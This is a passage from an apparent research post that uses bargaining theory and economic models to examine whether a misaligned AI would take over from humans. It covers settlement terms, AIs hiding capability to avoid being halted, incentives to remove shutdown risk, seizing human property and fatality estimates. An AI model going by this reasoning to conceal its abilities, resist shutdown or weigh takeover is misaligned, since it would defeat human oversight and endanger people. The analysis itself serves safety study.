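How humans used their AI would affect the size of this danger. They could build weapons to match the attacker's, which would threaten the attacker with heavy losses but make any war worse. Or they could use AI to repair software, detect diseases early and protect power stations, so that an attack would probably fail without humans having to destroy much in return. In Bressler and colleagues' model, states are best off when defence has this kind of advantage. That advantage is harder to achieve against disease or missiles than against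 an attack on software, and some defensive tools, such as an AI that finds software flaws, can also help an attacker.

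## What settlement can humans expect if the AI can fight at almost no cost?

An AI that could win a war while losing little might still prefer a deal, because it could lose even less that way. Barnett would then be right that both sides do better by avoiding war. But humans could still lose almost everything under such a deal, since its terms would depend on how much the AI had to lose by fighting.

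### Fearon's bargaining model

Goldstein's work on AI and war uses a model by the political scientist James Fearon. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates it with two people who have to divide $100. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all the money. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each person. Neither should accept less than that, but both would do better than by fighting if they agreed on a split that gave each at least $31.

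The same reasoning applies to an AI and humans who are dividing everything that both of them want. Count the total as 1, and suppose that the winner of a war takes it all. The AI wins with probability $p$. Fighting costs the AI $a$ and humans $h$, both as shares of the total. A war is then worth $p - a$ to the AI, so it will accept any share of at least that much. Humans expect $1 - p - h$ from a war, so they will concede at most $p + h$. Both sides prefer peace to war if the AI's share $x$ satisfies

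$$p - a < x < p + h.$$

These divisions make up the *bargaining range*. Humans keep whatever the AI doesn't get, so the most they can keep is $1 - p + a$.

Suppose the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a war would cost each side 0.2. A settlement would then give the AI between 40 and 80 per cent and leave humans between 20 and 60 per cent. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and a war would cost it only 0.01, it will accept no less than 98 per cent, so humans can keep at most 2 per cent. The table adds two more cases, and the cost to humans is 0.2 in all of them.

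| AI's chance of winning | Cost to the AI | Least that humans would accept | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0% | 20% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0% | 0.2% |

A peaceful deal exists in every row. One would exist even if the AI were certain to win and lost nothing by fighting, because humans would still rather avoid the war, but the only possible deal would then be human surrender.

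Humans can keep at most $1 - p + a$, which is the AI's risk of defeat plus its other costs of fighting. Humans' own losses don't raise this limit. If a war would be worse for humans but not for the AI, humans will settle for less, and the AI has no reason to offer more.

Where the deal falls within the range depends on how the two sides bargain. In one version of Fearon's model, one side makes a demand that the other can only accept or fight over, so it asks for as much as the other would concede. An AI making the demand would leave humans 20 per cent in the first row of the table and nothing in the other rows.

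The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a stronger AI to start more wars. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) explains that, in this theory, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. So a long peace between humans and a very powerful AI would be weak evidence that humans were doing well.

Fearon also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize however they like. He thinks they usually can, and mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. But people need a minimum amount of food, land and energy to stay alive. If the AI would concede only 2 per cent and humans needed 5 per cent to survive, many people would die under any deal the AI would accept, so they might as well fight. Barnett thinks the opposite is more likely, because a tiny share of a vastly larger economy could be enough for everyone to live well.

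### Misjudging the other side

If a deal always exists, something must stop rational opponents from reaching it. Fearon identifies hidden information and unenforceable promises as the two main obstacles.

Suppose an AI knows it would win a war 99 per cent of the time, but humans put its chance at 75 per cent. If war would cost each side 0.2 of what is at stake, the AI will accept a 79 per cent share and humans will concede up to 95 per cent, so they can still agree. If the AI's cost falls to 0.01, it holds out for 98 per cent, and humans choose to fight. The two sides can agree as long as their estimates differ by less than their combined costs, $a + h$. That limit falls from 40 percentage points to 21 in this example, so a smaller mistake is enough to cause a war.

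If humans underestimate the AI, it could tell them how strong it is. But a weak AI would have reason to make the same claim, and proving it might destroy the advantage. Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. The Russians refused to compromise because they were almost certain they would win a war. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces and thought it had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. It couldn't explain why without revealing its plans, and the Russians might not have believed it. An AI that had found a way into the world's power stations would face the same difficulty, since humans would fix the vulnerability as soon as the AI showed it to them.

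Goldstein adds reasons to expect bad estimates. AI and humans have never fought a war, so neither side has a past one to learn from. A weapon that works well against people might do nothing to a machine, or vice versa. Some leaders may also think of AI as a tool that will always obey, so they would put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent and see no reason to bargain.

An AI might also prefer to look weak. Mohseni models a case in which humans would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. If hiding its ability has a small enough downside and is likely enough to work, every highly capable AI hides it, including a well-meaning one that wants to keep running. Humans then can't learn from tests how capable the AI is, or treat concealment as a sign of bad intentions. They might refuse a deal because the AI looked easy to beat in tests. Mohseni recommends that humans not decide whether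 to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

Low costs can also make an AI bolder. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and it thinks a war is equally likely to cost humans 0.1 or 0.3. Humans would concede 70 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. The AI can demand 70 per cent and avoid war, or demand 90 per cent and accept a 50 per cent chance of war. If war would cost the AI 0.2, the larger demand is worth 65 per cent on average, so it demands 70 per cent instead. If war would cost it only 0.01, the larger demand is worth 74.5 per cent, so it takes the risk. Fearon proves more generally that, under broad conditions, a side that makes a demand without knowing its opponent's costs will always run some risk of war if its own costs are low enough.

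But the risk can shrink again when the AI is almost sure to win. If both sides know that it has a 99 per cent chance, humans will give up everything to avoid a war that would do them damage worth more than 1 per cent of what is at stake. The AI can then demand everything with little risk of refusal. This assumes that surrendering would leave people better off than losing a war. If they expected the AI to kill them either way, they would have much less reason to give in.

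Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, observes that states usually make coercive threats against much weaker opponents, which often refuse to give in. He argues that a state that gives in once may seem easy to push around, so it loses more by giving in than the thing demanded. A strong state can make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, but only if it understands the problem, and Sechser argues that military strength makes such information problems worse.

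*Coercion, Survival, and War*, a book about American crises with much weaker states since the Second World War, reports that these states resisted in half of the cases where the United States tried to coerce them. Half of those failures ended only in war. This suggests that an obvious advantage won't reliably produce a quick surrender. However, the weaker states might have hoped that the United States would lose interest, and humans could not count on that with an AI that wanted everything they had.

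### Promises that a stronger AI would break

Even if both sides agree about who would win, nobody can force an AI that keeps getting stronger to honour today's terms. This could lead humans to attack while they still have a good chance of winning.

Suppose control of the world yields 1 unit of value each year and humans value next year's unit at 90 per cent of this year's. Controlling everything forever is then worth 10 units. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance from next year on. If humans attack now, at a cost of 0.5 units, they can expect 6.5 units. If they wait, the most the AI can offer them now is everything this year. From next year it will demand 95 per cent, the most that humans would then concede. The remaining 5 per cent a year is worth 0.45 units to them today, so waiting is worth 1.45 units at most.

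Fearon derives a general condition for this kind of war. If the AI's chance of winning rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, humans value each year at a fraction $d$ of the one before, and a war costs them $h$, they attack early whenever

$$d\,p_2 - p_1 > h(1-d)^2.$$

In the example, the left side of the condition is 0.51 and the right side is 0.005. The AI's cost of fighting doesn't appear in the condition, so in this version of the model, raising it would not remove the humans' reason to strike. The humans fight to avoid the peace terms they would have to accept later, even if they don't expect the AI to attack.

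Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the danger of war is greatest when power shifts far and fast. A slow shift gives both sides time to adjust the deal a little each year. Goldstein worries that AI might gain power in sudden jumps, either because a larger model has abilities nobody predicted or because AI speeds up its own development.

The stronger side can reduce the danger by giving up some of its new strength, as an AI would if it accepted a limit on its computing power or left humans a working off switch. Goldstein thinks such concessions would be unusually hard to agree on, because they determine who will be stronger in the next round of bargaining. Humans would have the same difficulty if the AI asked for something that would make it more powerful. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because its leaders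 expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. The refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

A related problem arises when attacking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a face-to-face gunfight, but who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI would win 80 per cent of the wars it started and 50 per cent of those that humans started. No peaceful division is safe if this 30-point difference exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. If war would cost each side 20 points, the total is 40 and peace can hold. If the AI's cost falls to 1 point, the total is 21, and at least one side does better by attacking, whatever the division. Salib and Goldstein's payoff table describes the same kind of trap.

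Saklakov reaches a bleaker conclusion about an AI that would lose nothing by attempting a takeover. In his model, no stable peace is possible with such an AI, because humans can see that it has no reason to hold back, so they will try to shut it down first. A deal is possible in Fearon's model because humans can make concessions in exchange for peace, an option they don't have in Saklakov's. Saklakov's argument also matters mainly while humans can still shut the AI down.

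Both reasons to attack early weaken once the AI is far ahead. If its chance of winning is already 95 per cent and will rise to 99 per cent, humans in the earlier example gain nothing by striking now. The AI doesn't need to hurry either if it would win no matter who struck first. Wars caused by fear of the future are therefore most likely before the AI's lead becomes very large.

But the AI's inability to bind itself still hurts humans after that point. A deal that gives humans 2 per cent lasts only until the AI's risks and costs fall again. If those risks and costs fall to a tenth of their previous level, the AI can reopen the deal and offer no more than 0.2 per cent. Mohseni therefore advises that, while humans can still halt AI's development, they set up whatever will hold it to its promises. Anything they set up later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power and would have to bind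 an AI that might outthink the people enforcing it.

### Mohseni's test

A deal can be better for humans than war and still leave them much worse off than if nobody had built the AI. Mohseni asks when a deal would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources, and the result depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
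| $\kappa$ | The AI's capability, meaning how much it can produce toward its goals from one unit of resources |
| $\theta$ | The AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help |
| $\alpha$ | The weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (it cares about nothing else) |
| $x_h$ | The share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI |
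| $\gamma$ | The output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources |
| $\delta$ | The fraction of their earlier welfare that humans would lose if bargaining failed |

Mohseni proves that an AI that doesn't care about humans will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

$$x_h < (1-\theta) + \gamma.$$

The right-hand side adds two kinds of human leverage: the work the AI still needs from humans and the damage humans could do to it. Once the AI needs no human help, $\theta$ is 1 and the condition becomes $x_h < \gamma$, so humans must be able to destroy a larger share of the AI's output than the share of resources they need.

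For example, suppose humans need 5 per cent of the world's resources and can destroy 10 of the 100 units of output that an independent AI could produce. The threatened loss is 10 per cent, so the AI does better by leaving humans their 5 per cent. If growth then raises the AI's possible output to 1,000 units, the same damage amounts to 1 per cent, and the AI would rather suffer it than give up 5 per cent of the resources. The deal then fails by Mohseni's standard. A deal that is worse for humans is still possible, but it would leave them with less than 1 per cent of the resources, under a fifth of what they need.

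The result agrees with Fearon's model. In both models, if the AI is certain to win, humans can keep at most the share that the AI would lose by fighting. Mohseni adds a test of whether that share is enough.

Humans would have more leverage if the AI still depended on them. If the AI in the example would also lose 4.5 per cent of its output without human workers, the two kinds of leverage add up to 5.5 per cent, and a good deal is possible again, though the AI might not offer one. Mohseni shows that an AI with enough bargaining power pays humans only the greater of two amounts: what it must pay to keep them working, and what they could get by refusing to deal with it. Either could be less than they had before AI.

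We assume, but have not shown, that the cost of conflict will fall and that AI will need humans less as it improves. The deal in the example would hold if humans had defensive AI that made their ability to retaliate grow as fast as the attacker's output. Humans with little AI of their own would find it much harder to keep up.

An AI that cared about humans could treat them well without being afraid of them. But Mohseni finds that the amount of care needed rises with capability. For an AI that needs no human help, the weight on human welfare must be at least

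$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H},$$

where $b_H$ is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model's units. If humans need 5 per cent of resources, the minimum weight is 44 per cent when $\kappa$ is 10, 89 per cent when it is 100 and 99 per cent when it is 1,000. The exact figures mean little, because they depend on how one compares the AI's goals with human welfare. The minimum rises because a more capable AI gives up more of what it wants for each unit of resources it leaves to humans. AIs with modest goals are again an exception.

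### An AI that still wants what humans make

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about how a misaligned AI would treat humans who are too weak to punish it. If several AIs rule different areas and people can move between them, people will leave an AI that takes too much. Even an AI with no rivals would have reason to leave humans something, just as a secure dictator takes only part of what his subjects produce so that they keep working.

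Suppose humans produce 100 units a year. The AI can take all 100 once, after which production stops, or take 60 every year. If it values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, taking 60 every year is worth 600 units in total, so it chooses the yearly 60. It would take everything only if it valued each year at less than 40 per cent of the one before.

Thompson thinks humans might have some leverage even over an AI with no lasting interest in them, because it can't steal what they haven't made yet. If they refuse to produce more than they need to survive, the AI has to pay in advance for anything else it wants. On this view, the worst outcome requires an AI that humans can't punish or escape and that cares very little about the future. Humans do worse as their position weakens, and Thompson doesn't claim that living under such an AI would be pleasant.

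All of this depends on the AI wanting human output more than the land and energy used to produce it. If it could get 150 units a year from the same resources with its own machines, it would do better to remove the humans than to take 60 units from them. In Mohseni's terms, Thompson is describing an AI that still depends on humans. Farmers fed their horses while they needed them to pull ploughs, but Mohseni notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them.

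### Law, growth and an AI that leaves humans alone

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that humans could rely on law instead of shared values. If AIs and humans accepted the same laws, people could retire and live on income from their property. Mohseni replies that law protects a weak party by ensuring that a strong one loses something if it breaks the rules, and this works only while the loss is large compared with what the AI can produce. For the law to hold after humans had lost all their leverage, it would have to be enforced either by another AI, whose attitude to humans would then matter, or by a limit built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

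This reply is strong if there is a single AI but weaker if there are many, because they might enforce the law to protect their own property, as Barnett suggests. But they might be able to exclude humans from that protection without endangering each other. Communist revolutionaries often took landlords' estates while leaving other people's belongings alone. AIs could do something similar if they all recognised a clear line between AI and human owners.

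Economic growth might protect humans by reducing the share of resources they need. In the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, making resources ten times as productive in human hands cuts that share to a tenth of its previous size. In the example where the threatened damage fell to 1 per cent, humans would then need only 0.5 per cent, so the threat would again be enough to secure what they need. The outcome therefore depends on whether the share humans need falls as quickly as the damage they can threaten.

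Mohseni accepts that growth reduces the resources needed to support humans but doubts that their needs can shrink indefinitely, since people will always require some land, food and energy. If everyone lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, they would still cover about 4 per cent of the world's land, not counting farms, which now take up about a third of it. If humans have no leverage, needing less doesn't help them, because an AI that doesn't care about them still loses a little by leaving them anything.

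Mohseni concedes more to the objection that an AI might leave humans alone. If the AI could get all it wanted without touching anything humans have, humans would lose nothing when bargaining failed ($\delta$ would be zero). They could go on living as they did before AI and wouldn't need a deal. But if the AI wanted what humans have, it could make them poorer without a war by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

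### Do real wars fit the theory?

Bargaining theory, the standard account of war among political scientists, doesn't explain every war well. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, argues that it fits the 2003 Iraq War badly. Fearon attributes many wars to hidden information, but Lake thinks that leaders in both Washington and Baghdad deluded themselves. He adds that the theory leaves out the cost of governing a country after victory and the interest groups that can push a government into war. Debs and Monteiro disagree, arguing that shifting power and uncertainty can explain the war even if everyone involved was rational.

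Even a good theory of why wars happen might not predict them. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war between rational states but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. Rational leaders with incomplete information should take an opponent's tough bargaining as a sign that their own side is less likely to win, but Fearon doesn't know of a single clear case in which leaders did so. In their recent review, Lake and Wan consider doubts about leaders' rationality the main challenge to the theory.

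These problems weaken the prediction of peace more than they weaken the limit on what humans can get. Peace requires both sides to recognise a good deal and accept it, so angry or deluded humans could prevent it by starting a hopeless war. The limit depends only on the AI, since an AI that pursues its goals consistently won't give up more for peace than it expects to lose in a war.

If the AI expected humans to keep fighting when a rational opponent would surrender, it might offer them more to avoid the extra damage to itself. But threatening to fight to the end would gain humans almost nothing if they could do the AI almost no damage.

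## If takeover becomes cheap, is it still worth doing?

Barnett's main argument against war is that even the winner loses too much. Another of his arguments applies when the winner would lose very little. As AI's lead over humans grows, humans become easier to defeat, but they also become less of a threat and less of an obstacle, so an AI gains less by defeating them. If the gain shrinks along with the losses, small losses could still be enough to keep the peace.

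Barnett made this argument in the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. A commenter thought Barnett meant that takeover would be difficult. Barnett replied that it could be easy and still be a bad idea. An AI might calculate that it would have one paperclip fewer if it ruled the world than if it stayed at peace.

### When the cost and the gain both shrink

Whether Barnett is right depends on whether the gain from takeover or its cost shrinks faster. In the invented example below, the gain is how much more an AI would get from a successful takeover than from the peaceful alternative, before subtracting the cost.

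| Stage | Gain from takeover | Cost if it falls slowly | Cost if it falls quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and its opponents are about equal | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| AI is far ahead, but humans still run governments and data centres | 60 | 80 | 10 |
| Humans have little power and little that AI wants | 5 | 10 | 1 |

If the cost falls slowly, the AI never attacks. By the last stage, war costs only a twentieth of what it did at the start, but the AI stands to gain only 5. If the cost falls quickly, attacking is worthwhile from the middle stage onwards. A cost of 10 appears in both columns, but it deters the AI only in the last stage, when the gain is less than 10.

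In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett illustrates the last stage by comparing humans in the distant future with hunter-gatherers today. Hunter-gatherers have so little influence on the modern world that almost nobody's plans depend on defeating them. If they controlled the major governments, he says, people who strongly disagreed with their policies might have good reason to oppose them.

The comparison is less comforting about the middle stage, because humans, unlike hunter-gatherers, control the major governments. Hunter-gatherers also have no real say in what happens to the world, so humans in their position would already be disempowered, even if no AI ever attacked them. Barnett thinks this could be harmless, and compares it to immigration, which can reduce existing residents' influence while making them richer.

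Hunter-gatherers have also lost most of the land they once lived on, largely because farmers and settlers wanted to use it. Their land remained useful even as their weakness made them less threatening. An AI could similarly gain both safety and property by defeating humans, and only the gain in safety automatically shrinks as humans grow weaker. Barnett expects that humans could keep a lot of wealth from their investments after losing most of their power, but an AI could then profit by taking that wealth, since humans couldn't defend it.

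His argument is stronger when there is a risk of defeat, because an AI that has grown rich in peace has more to lose. Suppose humans own 40 units of wealth and an AI that loses a war loses everything. An AI with 100 units could accept up to a 29 per cent risk of defeat to seize the humans' 40, but an AI with 10,000 units could accept only about 0.4 per cent. The richer AI would have to be almost certain of winning to attack for property alone, though a sufficiently capable AI might be.

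### What else would an AI weigh?

Carlsmith's essay lists five things a rational AI would consider before attempting a takeover. Destruction costs affect some of them, but all five would remain even if those costs fell to zero.

| Carlsmith's term | What it means | If fighting destroys nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | How much the AI values the world it would control after winning | The AI wins an undamaged world, so takeover is more attractive |
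| Success probability | How likely the takeover is to work | The AI could still lose |
| Failed-takeover aversion | How bad the AI considers a failed attempt | Failure could still mean deletion or retraining |
| Inhibition | How much the AI dislikes what it would have to do to win | It might still object to lying or killing |
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much the AI values its best peaceful option | Peace might still give it most of what it wants |

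Carlsmith counts damage to what an AI would win as part of its ambition, meaning how much it wants to take over. Someone who would like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom might not want to rule it after a nuclear war, and would then have no reason to seize it if nuclear war were the only way to get it. An AI that had to share power with other AIs would probably also value winning less, because less would be left for its own goals.

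Suppose an AI values an undamaged world under its control at 100, peace at 80 and a failed takeover at 0. If a takeover has a 75 per cent chance of success, it is worth 75 on average, so the AI prefers peace even though fighting would destroy nothing. If success is certain, takeover is worth 100 and the AI prefers it. But if the AI dislikes deception enough to value any plan that requires it at 25 less, a takeover that relies on deception is worth only 75, and the AI prefers peace. A very capable AI could probably find a way to take over without deception, so greater capability can make an AI's inhibitions less of a deterrent as well as reduce the destruction.

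A case that Carlsmith takes from Bostrom shows most clearly why these considerations matter. An AI whose job is to make a single paperclip makes one, then takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make spares in case it doesn't. If the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded, takeover can raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. A 1 per cent risk that humans would respond by destroying the paperclip would easily outweigh that gain, so the AI would take over only if it had almost nothing to lose by trying.

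The AI might also care about more than one thing. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip but also wants to spend the next week with their family. Conquering the world would take them away from home for a month, so they would rather accept a slightly lower chance of making the paperclip. An AI might be able to do both, but it would have to be even more capable.

Carlsmith argues in his 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* that the case for expecting a takeover becomes much simpler if the AI can win easily by many different routes. The AI then needs only a slight reason to prefer the outcome of a takeover to its best peaceful option.

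This is the main point on which he and Barnett differ. If takeover costs nothing, a gain of one paperclip is enough to make it worthwhile. Barnett's argument works only if takeover always costs something or the AI gains nothing by it. Barnett could reasonably say that any real takeover has some cost, since even planning uses computing time. But the cost would have to stay above the gain as both became very small, and he hasn't shown that it would.

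### The price of safety

One possible gain from takeover is safety from shutdown, which Saklakov quantifies. In his model, the highest cost at which takeover is worthwhile depends on $d$, the value of a reward one step away as a fraction of a reward now, and $p$, the chance of shutdown at each step. At $d = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, that threshold is 48.75 steps of reward. With no chance of shutdown it is −1, because a takeover would use up one step of work and gain nothing.

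The table shows how the threshold changes between these cases. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. In the last column, a takeover can fail, and failure leads to permanent shutdown. The column shows how likely success must be for a costless takeover to be worthwhile.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Highest cost worth paying, in steps of reward | Chance of success needed if takeover is free |
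|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.01% | −0.02 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.1% | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 48.75 | 51% |
| 10% | 90 | 9% |

This partly supports Barnett. If humans became so weak that they could hardly ever shut the AI down, the AI would no longer gain anything by removing that risk. However, the risk has to be tiny. Saklakov shows that a free takeover is better than peace whenever $d$ is above $(1-\sqrt{p})/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of shutdown per step. An AI with $d = 0.99$ would therefore prefer peace only if $p$ were below about 1 in 9,800. For a less patient AI with $d = 0.9$, the threshold is 1 in 81.

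The result for zero risk also depends on the assumption that safety is the only thing an AI can win. If seizing human property raised the reward for winning by just over 1 per cent, a takeover with no destruction costs would be worthwhile for an AI with $d = 0.99$, even if humans could never shut it down. So the model shows only that a secure AI would not attack for the sake of security, and it doesn't rule out an attack for other gains.

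Another simplification, that the AI is perfectly safe after winning, makes takeover look better than it is. A real AI might still face rival AIs, accidents or faults in its own software. If takeover only halved the danger, from 1 per cent per step to 0.5 per cent, the threshold would fall from 48.75 to about 16.

The cost of takeover and the chance of shutdown are also fixed, so the only sensible choices are to attack immediately or never. Saklakov acknowledges that waiting could make sense if the AI expected its chances to improve. In reality, the chance of shutdown would also depend on how the AI behaved and what humans thought it was planning.

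Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to remove any way of shutting it down, especially if it is patient. His examples don't support a conclusion that strong, since attacking is the better choice in only two of his six cases. Whether attacking is better depends on the AI's patience, the danger it faces and the cost of attacking.

### Humans could build a rival

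Barnett's critics give several reasons why an AI might want to remove humans even if they are weak. His general answer is that rational parties can bargain instead of fighting, which addresses some of these reasons better than others.

One commenter pointed out that humans remain an indirect threat as long as they can create new AIs with different goals. A company could do this with computers and either skilled staff or older AIs that can do the staff's work. Humans could therefore be far too weak to win a war themselves but still able to build an AI that could win one.

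The obvious bargain is for humans to stop building AIs above a certain level in return for peace and a share of the wealth. Humans might even want this, because the next AI could be more dangerous to them than the present one. But the deal would have to bind every company and government with enough computers to build a rival AI. If there were 20 of them, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that at least one did so that year would be about 18 per cent.

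An AI could reduce this risk by inspecting data centres or controlling the supply of advanced chips. But that would give it power over one of the most important technologies humans have, so the bargain would require humans to give up part of what the AI would have taken by force. Both of Goldstein's main worries about bargaining apply here too: it is hard to measure what a new AI can do, and each side has reason to doubt the other's promises.

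Barnett's better answer is his prediction that many AIs with different goals will compete. An AI that already has a dozen rivals gains little by preventing humans from building one more, and defeating humans would not remove the existing dozen. The fear of human-built rivals matters most to a single AI that is far ahead of all others, a situation he considers unlikely.

### Humans could shut it down or retrain it

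This is the main reason Barnett gives for granting AIs legal rights. He thinks letting an AI own property, make contracts and sell its work would remove most of its motive for hiding its goals and trying to escape.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is like giving money to burglars so that they won't have to sneak around at night. He argues that wherever the law sets limits, a capable AI with different goals from ours will look for profitable ways to break them. If it can't own property, it will look for ways to get some. If it can own property but can't legally evade taxes or stockpile weapons, it will look for ways to do those things whenever they would serve its goals.

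Rights only have to make the best peaceful option better than the best attack, so they can prevent a takeover even though, as Byrnes correctly says, they can't satisfy every wish. In Saklakov's model, rights that cut the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent per step to 0.1 per cent would lower the highest cost at which a takeover is worthwhile from 48.75 steps to 8. A takeover that cost 20 steps would no longer be worthwhile, but one that cost 2 still would be. Rights therefore do most to prevent a takeover while its cost is still fairly high.

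The AI would also have to believe that humans would keep the bargain. Barnett imagines a person whom aliens have created in a laboratory. The aliens promise to compensate the person for admitting to goals that conflict with their own, but they might freeze the person first and pay later. Few people would find this reassuring. Barnett concludes that paying AIs isn't enough unless the law protects them and what they earn.

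A commenter who works on AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if an AI is hostile) agreed that legal enforcement would help but thought Barnett overstated the difference. Every deal carries some risk that the other side won't pay. Governments can also take rights away, and an openly misaligned AI would be an unpopular property owner.

This weakness in the bargain shrinks as the AI gets stronger, because an AI that humans can't shut down doesn't have to rely on their promises. But it also doesn't need the bargain to keep itself safe. Bargaining over shutdown therefore matters most in the middle stage, when humans can still delete the AI but it has a reasonable chance of stopping them.

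### Humans own things it could use

An AI that had nothing to fear from humans might still want their land, energy and materials. That motive for takeover could become stronger as AI improves. One critic of arguments like Barnett's gives the example of the United States and Mexico. The United States could probably conquer Mexico, but much of what it gets from Mexico is the product of people's work, and their skills are hard to take by force. If AI did the work instead, the most valuable things in Mexico would be its land and minerals, which a conqueror could take.

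Unlike security, property is easy to bargain over. An AI can buy land one field at a time, and humans can sell it without giving up everything else. Stealing the land instead would then save the AI only the purchase price. But if the AI would lose almost nothing by taking the land, the humans would have to accept a very low price.

How much an AI would gain by taking human property also depends on when it does so. Suppose the AI's economy doubles every year. If humans own as much useful property as the AI does, seizing all of it would save the AI a year of growth. If they own 1 per cent as much, it would save about five days. The gain shrinks as the AI grows, as Barnett expects, and eventually becomes minute compared with the long-run resources beyond Earth. But if the takeover set the AI back by only an hour, saving five days would still make it worthwhile.

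Leaving humans alone could also limit what the AI could build. For example, heavy industry on a large enough scale could make the Earth too hot for people to live on. Barnett thinks the two sides could agree on a form of growth that avoids this, but the agreement would slow the AI down, and the AI would accept that only if breaking the agreement would leave it worse off.

Barnett considers a similar objection, that AIs might treat humans the way humans treat wild animals, which they often kill without hostility when they clear a forest or build a road. He gives three reasons why AIs might treat humans better. Humans can negotiate and make agreements, which animals can't. Humans might also improve their own abilities, perhaps by running their minds on computers. And AIs might adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents because each of them will eventually be outdated, much as people support norms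 that protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old.

The ability to negotiate is a difference, but it helps only if the AI has something to gain from an agreement. Improved humans might be able to offer more, if they improved fast enough to keep up with AI. Byrnes is sceptical about norms. He argues that human norms are stable because nearly everyone cares about them for their own sake and will punish the few who don't, even when doing so is against their own interests. If almost every AI followed a norm only when it benefited from doing so, the police and judges meant to enforce the norm would be as unreliable as everyone else.

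Barnett replies that people learned to respect property and contracts because doing so worked, and that rational AIs would learn the same. That is plausible for dealings between AIs of similar strength, but they would have less reason to extend the same respect to humans.

Byrnes also describes a gain that an AI couldn't bargain for. In this example, an AI has a contract with some humans who manage their part of the work badly, and it could expect to double its wealth if they died. It would have a 40 per cent chance of getting caught if it released a disease, but it decides the risk is worth taking. In theory, both sides would do better if the humans paid it not to release the disease. But the AI can't ask for payment without revealing the plan, and if the humans did pay, it or another AI could come back with a larger demand.

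Barnett thinks this is unlikely in the near future, because a pandemic would damage an economy that AI still depended on, and the survivors would strike back. Later, he expects humans to matter so little that an AI would have no strong reason to harm them. He accepts that some AIs might extort money from humans but doubts that this would leave people worse off than if nobody had built AI, since AI would also create a lot of wealth. He hopes humans could at least have a comfortable retirement, though he says he hasn't fully defended that view.

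## Does a takeover that is cheap for the AI do little harm to humans?

After a takeover, the comfortable retirement that Barnett hopes for would depend on how the winning AI chose to treat humans, and we can't infer that from how much the AI lost in winning.

A takeover that does little damage to what the AI values could be a quiet change of management or the death of nearly everyone, since a misaligned AI may not count human deaths as a cost. (Mohseni's model keeps the two apart by using separate terms for the two sides' losses.)

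### Four kinds of takeover

The cost to the AI and the harm to humans can each be high or low, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Mild for humans | Severe for humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap for the AI** | Governments rely on the AI more and more until it runs them. Nobody fights, and people go on living comfortably. | The AI kills most people by a method that doesn't affect machines, and its data centres never stop running. |
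| **Costly for the AI** | Engineers wreck the leading chip factories while they are empty. The AI still wins but spends ten years rebuilding, and it leaves people alone. | A nuclear war destroys cities, power grids and most data centres before the AI wins. |

### How many people might die?

The most detailed public estimates are in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in 2025. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people now alive to die, on average, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. The average includes cases in which almost nobody dies and cases in which everybody does.

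These numbers depend on Greenblatt's definitions. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, unless they gained it through deals with humans that the AIs mostly honour. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He counts changing someone against their will so drastically that they become a different person as death, but not *uploading* (scanning a person's brain and running it on a computer) if the person agrees or would be happy with the result on reflection.

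He thinks people might die in three ways. AIs might kill them to win or keep power. Once in control, AIs might expand their industry so fast that the Earth became uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. Or AIs might actively want to kill people, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training that the AIs ended up with strange preferences about them.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
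|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| A wish to kill | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| All three together | No figure | 25% | 50% |

In his figures for the takeover itself, Greenblatt assumes that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The rows don't add up exactly, because the causes overlap and he rounds his numbers.

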